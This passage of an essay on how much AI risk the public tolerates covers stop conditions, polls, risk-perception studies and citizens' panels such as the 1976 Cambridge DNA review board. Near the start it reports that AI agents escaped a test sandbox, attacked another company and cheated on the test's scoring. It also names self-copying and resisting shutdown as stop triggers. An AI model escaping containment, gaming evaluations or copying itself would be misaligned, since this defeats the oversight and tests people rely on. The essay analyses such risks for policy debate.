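People can also agree beforehand on events that would force a stop, even if they disagree about the odds. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million expects such an event never to happen, so they should have little reason to reject the condition. Useful conditions are ones that outsiders can check, such as a model breaking into a real computer system or copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of such concrete developments more useful than forecasts of extinction, because a forecaster's track record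 on them is informative.

Something close to the first condition has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mostly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall only a "smattering of headlines", far fewer than Coxon's resignation drew. This is a problem for forecasters who expect warning events to lead to protective rules, because a warning may have little effect unless somebody has already decided what must follow from it.

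A company can withdraw its own pledge, as Anthropic did, so a regulator might have to hold the power to enforce the stop. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Staged releases and stop conditions work only while people can still turn the system off. If a superintelligence could resist being turned off, the decision to build it would be the last one these methods could inform, and it would have to rest on evidence from the earlier stages. Someone who would refuse the risk at the top of the credible range should then refuse to build it until the range has narrowed.

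## What level of AI risk does the public tolerate?

To reject a risk as too high, people need some idea of what level would be acceptable. Most polls about AI measure whether people are worried, not what level of risk they would accept. Worried people can still accept a risk, as nervous passengers do when they board a plane. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to measuring acceptable risk by asking whether people would accept specific risks.

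### What Australians would accept

University of Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel describes the SARA survey in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half rejected AI that would solve climate change and lengthen lives by 20 years but carry a 1% risk of catastrophe.

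This is much stricter than maximizing expected lifespan would require. Someone with 40 years left who took the second offer would live another 59.4 years on average, even assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. Bostrom's risk limit for the same 20 extra years is 33%. The answers also suggest that Olle Häggström was roughly right to guess that most people would refuse such a gamble.

The first question is harder to interpret because, as Noetel reports it, it mentions the benefit of waiting but no downside. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save more lives than that, on average, only if the catastrophe killed more than about 1.3 billion people. Nobody knows how many of the 80% would still choose the delay after hearing this.

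### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flight according to expert forecasts, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts' estimates. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so the lower figure means about 600,000 deaths a year. He compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The 2022 forecasting tournament gives almost exactly these multiples if the expected deaths are spread over the 75 years to 2100. The calculation below assumes extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and any smaller catastrophe a tenth as many.

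| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 31 million | 246 million |
| Expected deaths from a smaller catastrophe | 13 million | 74 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.3 million |
| Multiple of deaths from flying | about 4,000 | about 28,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with daily plane crashes is misleading. People would see the crashes happening, and airlines would stop flying within days. The superforecasters, by contrast, thought there was a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe of this size would happen. Noetel also writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, although the forecasts cover the rest of the century and include systems that nobody has built.

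About 70% of the lower total comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor trust least. But even if the superforecasters' figures were 100 times too high, AI would still cause about 40 times as many expected deaths as flying.

The choice of flying as the comparison matters more. On the superforecasters' figures, AI is about half as deadly as road traffic, and each person's risk of death from it is about 7 in 100,000 a year. That equals the risk of taking six flights a day, but it is below the British upper limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. A British safety regulator can therefore tolerate a forecast risk that is 4,000 times too high for an airline passenger.

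Applied strictly, the aviation standard would allow AI to cause 150 expected deaths a year, or 11,250 by 2100. The chance of extinction by then would have to stay below 1.4 in a million, about half the risk that Arthur Compton reportedly thought barely acceptable for the first atomic test. Few of the 94% can have had such a number in mind. They probably think of flying as very safe and want AI to be very safe too.

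The answers to the other question support this reading. If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% risk, at least 44% of the sample wanted that level of safety but did not refuse the risk. A 1% risk of extinction is about 7,000 times what the aviation standard would allow. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the risk would be about 700 times too high. Many people seem to state a strict standard and then relax it when offered something valuable in return.

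### Polls on pace and prohibition

American pollsters have asked much more often about the speed of AI development than about levels of risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled by the news agency AP and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. The figure was already 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026), so the shock of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September does not seem to have created this opinion.

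Pollsters get less consistent answers when they ask what should happen next. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from late September, gave people four options. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full split in the answers. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked 2,000 adults whether they supported an immediate pause. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the institute's survey, published a new one in 2026. It asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

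| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on the AP-NORC poll | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What should companies do about powerful AI? | Stop until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, continue 14%, speed up 5% |
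| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Support 64% |
| Mousicos, on the 2026 Bryson Gillette survey | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Oppose 58% |

Support for stopping AI was 64% in a survey that asked about a pause by itself, but 30% in one that also offered the choice of slowing down. The surveys were a year apart and described the technology differently, so the added choice may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. A government that quoted only the 64% figure would overstate the demand for a halt.

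In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of adults thought that superhuman AI should not be developed under current conditions. This figure combines two groups. Transformer reports that 30% thought it should never be developed, while another 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description of superhuman AI that respondents read before answering. The description referred to "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and to many researchers' view that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or weeks. Respondents had also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI, including the end of disease and the extinction of humanity. They were therefore better informed than people who answer without preparation, but they had also just been thinking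 about extinction.

Americans agree more on regulation. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from March, found that 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Competition with China was important to 69%, according to El Balad, but 81% put safety ahead of leading the race.

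### Whom people trust to decide

Few people trust AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 23% of the Australians in SARA trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Many Americans don't trust politicians on AI either. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party more than the other.

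In a Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 61% of voters chose a part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, but only because the poll divided government into three options.

The Future of Life Institute also offered scientific bodies as an answer. International scientific organisations ranked first, national government agencies a close second, and the companies fourth. These preferences fit better with regulators setting a limit than with developers deciding, but they do not show whether people would want regulators or scientists to choose the limit.

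### Why people judge some risks more harshly than others

People often want strict limits on technologies that kill few people. In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th, and their rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year.

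The League members thought nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, but they considered it highly risky because they thought a single accident could be disastrous. Deaths in an average year are a poor measure of risk for a technology whose worst accident has not yet happened.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped the qualities that make a risk seem worse into two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a risk if they feel unable to control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if those in danger are not those who benefit. A risk is unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science, or if its harm comes late. The more people dreaded a risk, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. Among AI risks, extinction would score high on both factors, while bad cooking advice from a chatbot would score low.

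Some of these reactions are reasonable grounds for a stricter limit. Hansson objects to risks that fall on people who get little of the benefit, and British regulators treat one large accident more severely than many small ones. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason, because a new technology may turn out to be safe. It justifies some caution while nobody knows whether the technology is safe, and less as evidence accumulates.

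People can be stricter with self-driving vehicles than with human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of different sizes, with some judging human drivers and others judging self-driving vehicles. People tolerated self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

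Insisting that automated cars be much safer than human drivers can lead to more deaths. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 30,000, switching would save 10,000 lives a year. But people who insisted on a fourfold improvement would wait until the cars would kill only 10,000.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found two causes, in studies with 4,566 participants, for the public's demand that automated cars be much safer than human drivers. People tend to distrust algorithms, and they tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems like a step down to them. Neither cause can explain all of the public's caution about superintelligence. Automated cars replace human drivers, who already kill people, whereas superintelligence would add a new danger to the existing ones, unless it also prevented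 other disasters.

People want a human involved even where an AI does better. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who works with the pollsters, took this as a sign of distrust. The preference may also be sensible, because a doctor and an AI together could be more accurate than the AI alone.

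### How experts and the public differ

AI experts expect more good from the technology than the public does. In an April 2025 Pew report, 56% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found a similar gap in ratings of 71 possible effects of AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and they gave risk less weight in their overall opinion.

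The public is more pessimistic than experts about some effects of AI, but on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts gave much higher odds than the public of an AI disaster short of a global catastrophe. This may be because experts know more about how such a disaster could happen, while the public's pessimism is more about jobs and daily life.

The two groups also have similar fears. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues also named malicious use more often than loss of control.

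In Slovic's studies, experts could support their risk rankings with death statistics. No such statistics exist for extinction by AI, so experts who disagree with the public about it cannot claim that the public has ignored the data. Like the public, these experts are judging how bad the worst case could be.

In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This is evidence against the hope of some AI supporters that people will worry less as they learn more, but it is weaker than it looks. The test included AI's ability to deceive people and to avoid being shut down, so anyone who believed AI could do these things got a higher score and had more reason to worry. Respondents who used AI every day, or who called themselves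 experts, were more open to letting companies decide.

### How much the answers can bear

People's survey answers about risk often don't reflect the size of the risk, which makes the answers less useful. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told groups of people different odds of dying from an accident at a chemical plant, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The groups' ratings of the plant's safety hardly differed. People distinguished the odds better when the researchers also gave them detailed information about car accidents.

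SARA's comparison with aviation is useful because most people have a better sense of how safe flying is than of what 1 in 30 million means. But the choice of comparison also affects people's answers, as the National Research Council warned about risk ladders. If SARA had offered driving as the standard, people who accepted it would have seemed to tolerate thousands of times more deaths.

A better survey would use the self-driving study's method and give different people different numbers. One group might consider a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another a delay that cuts it from 5% to 4%. If 80% of both groups supported the delay, researchers would learn that people generally want caution, but almost nothing about how much risk they tolerate.

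The trade-offs are also hypothetical, and people may change their minds when they face the consequences. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Since the prospect of paying $5 more a month reduced support by more than a third, the prospect of losing ten years of new medicines could plausibly reduce the 80% support for a delay.

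People may also agree with whatever statement is put to them. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 39% of low scorers supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. When they had to choose between positions on superhuman AI, only 23% of the same group wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, but a 16-point gap is too large to be just chance.

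"AI" can mean a chatbot to one respondent and a future superintelligence to another. To deal with this, the pilot survey in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) had separate questions about existing systems and imagined ones. It also covered both what respondents thought and what they had heard from others, which matters because few people have experience of a dangerous AI model.

Believing that AI is dangerous may not affect how people vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Similarly, in an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, about 22% of American adults thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily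 life.

These voters may feel powerless, although Jain's title implies that they do not care. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter who thinks neither party would reduce the risk has little reason to choose between them on that basis. Jain's poll also came before the events of September, when the subject reached a much larger audience.

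Despite these problems, the polls consistently show that few Americans want AI to develop faster and that large majorities want somebody outside the companies to check its safety. They are much weaker evidence for any particular level of tolerable risk. SARA's even split at 1% is the best evidence available, but it comes from one question in one country, and the result might have been very different if the question had mentioned a cure for cancer instead of climate change.

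### Does using AI count as accepting the risk?

More than a billion people use AI, and the number is growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which an average of 66% of people used AI regularly or semi-regularly. Someone who follows Starr's method might conclude from this use that the public has accepted the risk, regardless of what people say in polls.

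Rising use of AI does not necessarily show growing acceptance, since in the United States worry has risen too. Quinnipiac University polls found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Minderoo (2026), which campaigns for safer AI in Australia, also found daily use growing there despite people's concerns.

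People can use AI and consistently oppose its development. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help but does not measurably lower the chance of extinction, because hundreds of millions of others keep using it. Even a person who would vote to ban superintelligence therefore has a reason to use today's AI, just as people who want stricter limits on air pollution keep driving to work.

Many people also have little choice about using AI. The share of Americans using it daily at work rose from 15% to 23% during the same months of 2025, according to NORC, and some of them presumably have employers who expect it. About a third of Americans have a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and smaller shares have doorbells or thermostats with AI features. Buying such a device is little evidence that someone accepts a risk of human extinction.

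People's use of chatbots is better evidence of whether they tolerate the product's ordinary risks, such as invented facts. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, only 21% of Americans said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, so many users seem to know about the problem. They can also protect themselves by checking the answers or no longer using the chatbot.

Some people refuse to use AI, but this is also weak evidence of how they view catastrophic risk. When SARA's researchers asked what stopped people from using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies. Someone who avoids chatbots to protect their medical records may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction.

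The Health and Safety Executive counts a risk as tolerated only if people have some trust that it is being controlled, so people's use of AI does not show that they tolerate its wider risk. Most Americans think the government regulates AI too little, and about three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

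## Do deliberating citizens judge technical risks well?

Polls mostly record what people think before they have studied a question. Supporters of citizens' assemblies expect people to judge better after hearing and debating the evidence, and past cases offer some ways to test that expectation.

A group of citizens that judges a technical risk well should know more at the end than at the start, and should base its conclusion on reasons from every side. A second group briefed by different people should reach roughly the same conclusion. The verdict should also affect the decision, since otherwise its quality makes no difference. Agreement with experts would be a poor test of judgment because the experts disagree about AI. A good outcome isn't enough either, because a group can accept a reckless gamble and be lucky.

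### The laboratory dispute in Cambridge

The best-documented case began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that many of them voluntarily postponed the more worrying experiments in 1974, then met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on conditions for going ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, based its guidelines largely on those discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 for the least dangerous work to P4 for the most dangerous.

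Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. It advertised the required public meeting in a local paper's classifieds, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists thought the plan unsafe. In June a Boston weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park. But he also reasonably asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

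The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds. He also decided against mixing advocates with neutral citizens, since the advocates would spend their time trying to win over the rest. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the people he picked:

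- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University

The nine members were not a random sample. Two had held elected office in the city, and Scheffler describes Krimsky as close to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had warned about the research. None of the nine was a research scientist in the field.

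The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. That is about two and a half times as long as the Global Citizens' Assembly spent learning about climate policy. Vellucci had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, but the board asked for proof "beyond all reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal courts.

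In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed almost all of the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

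The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, write a safety manual and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. Laboratories also had to try to detect any organisms surviving in their workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could shut them down. The ordinance banned any experiment too hazardous to do in a P3 laboratory with bacteria chosen because they were unlikely to spread to people.

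### How well the board judged

The most persuasive praise came from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had opposed the research and whose side lost. He said the board had been highly successful at educating itself and had "exercised sober judgement". The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Nobody tested the members' knowledge before and after, so the opinions of these two well-informed people on opposite sides are about the best evidence available.

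The board's verdict has also held up. Later studies found that the engineered bacteria generally competed poorly with ordinary ones, and Cambridge Day reports that nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research in the 50 years since. But the board could not have known this, and a board that had approved the work without conditions would look just as wise today.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people were almost entirely concerned with accidents and "completely ignored" the possibility of bioterrorism. The public took this narrow focus from the experts, whose guidelines were about keeping organisms inside laboratories. Sullivan likewise asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and directed its members to study containment, monitoring and the handling of accidents. The board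 ruled that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside its task. A citizens' assembly on AI could miss just as much if its instructions were equally narrow.

The Cambridge case can't show whether a different briefing would have produced a different verdict, since there was only one board. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them, so there is no way to tell how much the polish mattered. The board did at least question witnesses from both sides, and for much longer than a council hearing would have allowed.

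The board's influence is much less in doubt. Its recommendations became law within two months, and the law was strict enough that David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city prohibited experiments the NIH would allow. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in New York until Harvard's P3 laboratory was finished.

In the council's final debate, Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the proposals through, said that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. This is the race argument familiar from AI debates, applied to a city. The council accepted that it could not stop the research everywhere, but still set conditions on the research it could control.

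Ordinary residents also helped by uncovering local facts, a task that has little to do with judging probabilities. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in 1980, the board reconvened. According to Scheffler, it found that many nearby buildings were served by wooden sewer pipes that were over a century old and known for leaking into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would be connected to them. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. In June 1982 a technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president took water samples from the sewers.

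### Did the rules create an industry?

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest concentrations of biotechnology companies, and people often credit the 1977 rules. Observer (2026) draws the lesson for AI: "Regulation did not kill the future. It built it." The idea has a scholarly source in Feldman and Lowe (2008), who argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry.

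Biogen's internal documents, which Scheffler studied, support a more modest claim. The company's American advisers insisted that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance", which in practice meant Cambridge. An investor warned that the local rules would limit what the company could do there. Biogen's finance chief agreed that the rules were stricter than elsewhere in the country, but he had found no suitable site in Somerville. Officials in Malden were worried about the work, while Cambridge had already debated it.

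The Genetics Institute, another new company, first chose a building in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. One founder said he would be willing to swallow anything the company made, but the 200 or so residents who came to a meeting about the laboratory were unconvinced. The city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It met further opposition in Boston, where it opened a laboratory, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

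The rules reassured companies that already wanted to be near Cambridge's universities. They offered certainty, which mattered even more once banks began asking for proof of city approval before lending. But biotechnology also grew quickly around San Francisco, where companies preferred towns with lenient rules or none.

Biogen also helped to negotiate the rules that replaced the ones the citizens had written. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the citizens' rules, which came to light only when Biogen made its enquiries. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted having to renew its permit in public every year, and the city settled for an annual inspection. The council passed the new version in 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that councillors added an amendment making companies help pay for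 enforcement.

By 1990 the city had issued 24 permits for research and pilot facilities, according to Chalfen (1990), but it had no recombinant DNA factories because it was too crowded and expensive. About 130 companies hold permits today. By 2024, around 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules, many adopted to attract companies rather than to calm fears.

The industry's growth would not show that the board judged the danger correctly, even if the rules had created the whole industry, because a city can profit from an industry that harms its residents. A better sign is that the public came to trust the arrangement. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports in its slides that residents "feel protected by the process" and that disputes over laboratories are now about noise, light and parking. The department helps to run that process,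 so it is not a neutral judge, but its claim about the disputes is at least easy to check.

### People who attend and people who are recruited

People who attend a public hearing may think quite differently from a recruited panel. This happened in Britain in 2003, when the government sponsored GM Nation, a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 local meetings or fill in a questionnaire. The organisers received about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

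The organisers expected people with strong opinions to be the most eager to take part, so they also recruited 77 members of the public who were not involved in the issue. These recruits were split into ten small groups that met twice, two weeks apart, and they looked into the subject between meetings. They were less hostile than the people who had chosen to take part, and more of them were undecided. As they learned more, they became more willing to see possible benefits, such as new medicines or help for poorer countries, but also more worried about the risks.

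The questionnaire results overstated how firmly the country opposed GM crops. But the opposition was not just the work of activists, since people with no stake in the argument also grew more uneasy as they studied it. Learning more did not bring them round to the industry's view, contrary to what supporters of a technology often hope. However, the group had only 77 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size could easily be off by 11 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

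The debate had limited influence. In March 2004 the government decided against a general ban and approved one GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. The company behind it withdrew the crop within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Campaigners could count the withdrawal as a victory, although the citizens had not made that decision.

This is a reason to distrust any public deliberation on AI that relies on whoever turns up. People who come to a meeting about superintelligence probably have stronger views than their neighbours, in one direction or the other. Sullivan avoided this problem by approaching residents himself, although he could still have chosen people he expected to find reasonable.

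### Trials on AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes one of the first public exercises on AI risk, held in June 2023. The participants were 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex, income and region. An online tool showed them pairs of statements about what they might want to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public, and they chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add their own statements. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including the five most popular, and the organisers wrote the rest.

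The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they did not understand was "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to scrap the rules and let the technology "run wild" came last. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 groups, the three highest-scoring groups were about oversight, understanding and governance. Among the groups about specific dangers, the one on misuse scored highest. The group on advanced AI, which included the fear that it might take over, came sixth overall.

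Only six of the thousand participants deliberated, by discussing the results with OpenAI. The rest just compared statements on a screen. The organisers found the six by contacting some of the first people who had expressed interest, so they were not a representative sample. In the discussion, one regular user was surprised to find out that a chatbot did not generally learn from his conversations with it, so he could not teach it anything lasting. Nobody measured what the other 994 knew or whether they changed their minds.

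The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as the statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense for an exercise meant to help design tests for language models, but it left participants no way to reject the whole risk, so the results do not measure how many Americans would have preferred no AI.

OpenAI had promised only to take part, consider the results and respond. It agreed that the field needed more thorough tests for overreliance, but its response mostly described work it was already doing. The process drew some of the company's attention but had very little influence on its decisions.

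Anthropic used public input more directly later that year, when it worked with the same organisation to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans and trained a small research model on the result. This showed that a developer can train a model on citizens' preferences, but the model was an experiment rather than a product.

Deliberative polls are better suited to measuring the effects of discussion. Researchers survey a sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on generative AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. Rose, who worked at Meta, writes that the programme has since grown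 into a joint effort by several companies to ask people around the world how AI should be designed.

He also lists newer American efforts, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. These could be more useful tests of influence, because public bodies make laws while companies only design products.

Participants in the three trials from 2023 answered questions about priorities, principles and the behaviour of chatbots, but not about what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. The answers from the 1,000 Americans who wanted more oversight therefore don't show whether they would have accepted a 1% chance of disaster or refused a one-in-a-million chance.

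Cambridge went further in 1977 by banning the most hazardous class of experiment, though it did not set a number either. The ban resembles the capability thresholds that some researchers now propose for AI. An assembly could similarly ban, for example, any model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Citizens may find such a rule easier to discuss than a probability. But somebody would still have to decide how sure the developer must be that its model can't do this, and "beyond all reasonable doubt" could allow anything from a 5% chance that it can to a one-in-a-million chance.

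### One hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Harvard held a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results of identical surveys given before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

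The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median moved further, from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, because it could move only in whole ranges.

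People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity. After an hour of argument, newcomers tended to be more pessimistic than people who knew the subject well. But the expert row covers only ten people, so 20% is two people, and the sample is far too small to rely on.

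Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But confidence is weak evidence of learning, because a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. Confidence rose most among the newcomers, who had just heard one well-prepared case. A short factual test, with questions that both Soares and his critics accepted as fair, would have helped to distinguish learning from persuasion.

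The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with slightly different wording. Ninety-three per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so that figure could hardly rise. The study cannot show how the general public would respond to the same hour, least of all people who think the whole subject is silly.

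The study also cannot show what a balanced briefing would do. Kestin raised objections, but nobody argued the other side with Soares's commitment, and Soares also helped to write the study. No comparison group heard a sceptic, such as Arvind Narayanan, or simply answered the survey twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have raised their estimates because they felt that was the expected answer. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the following week.

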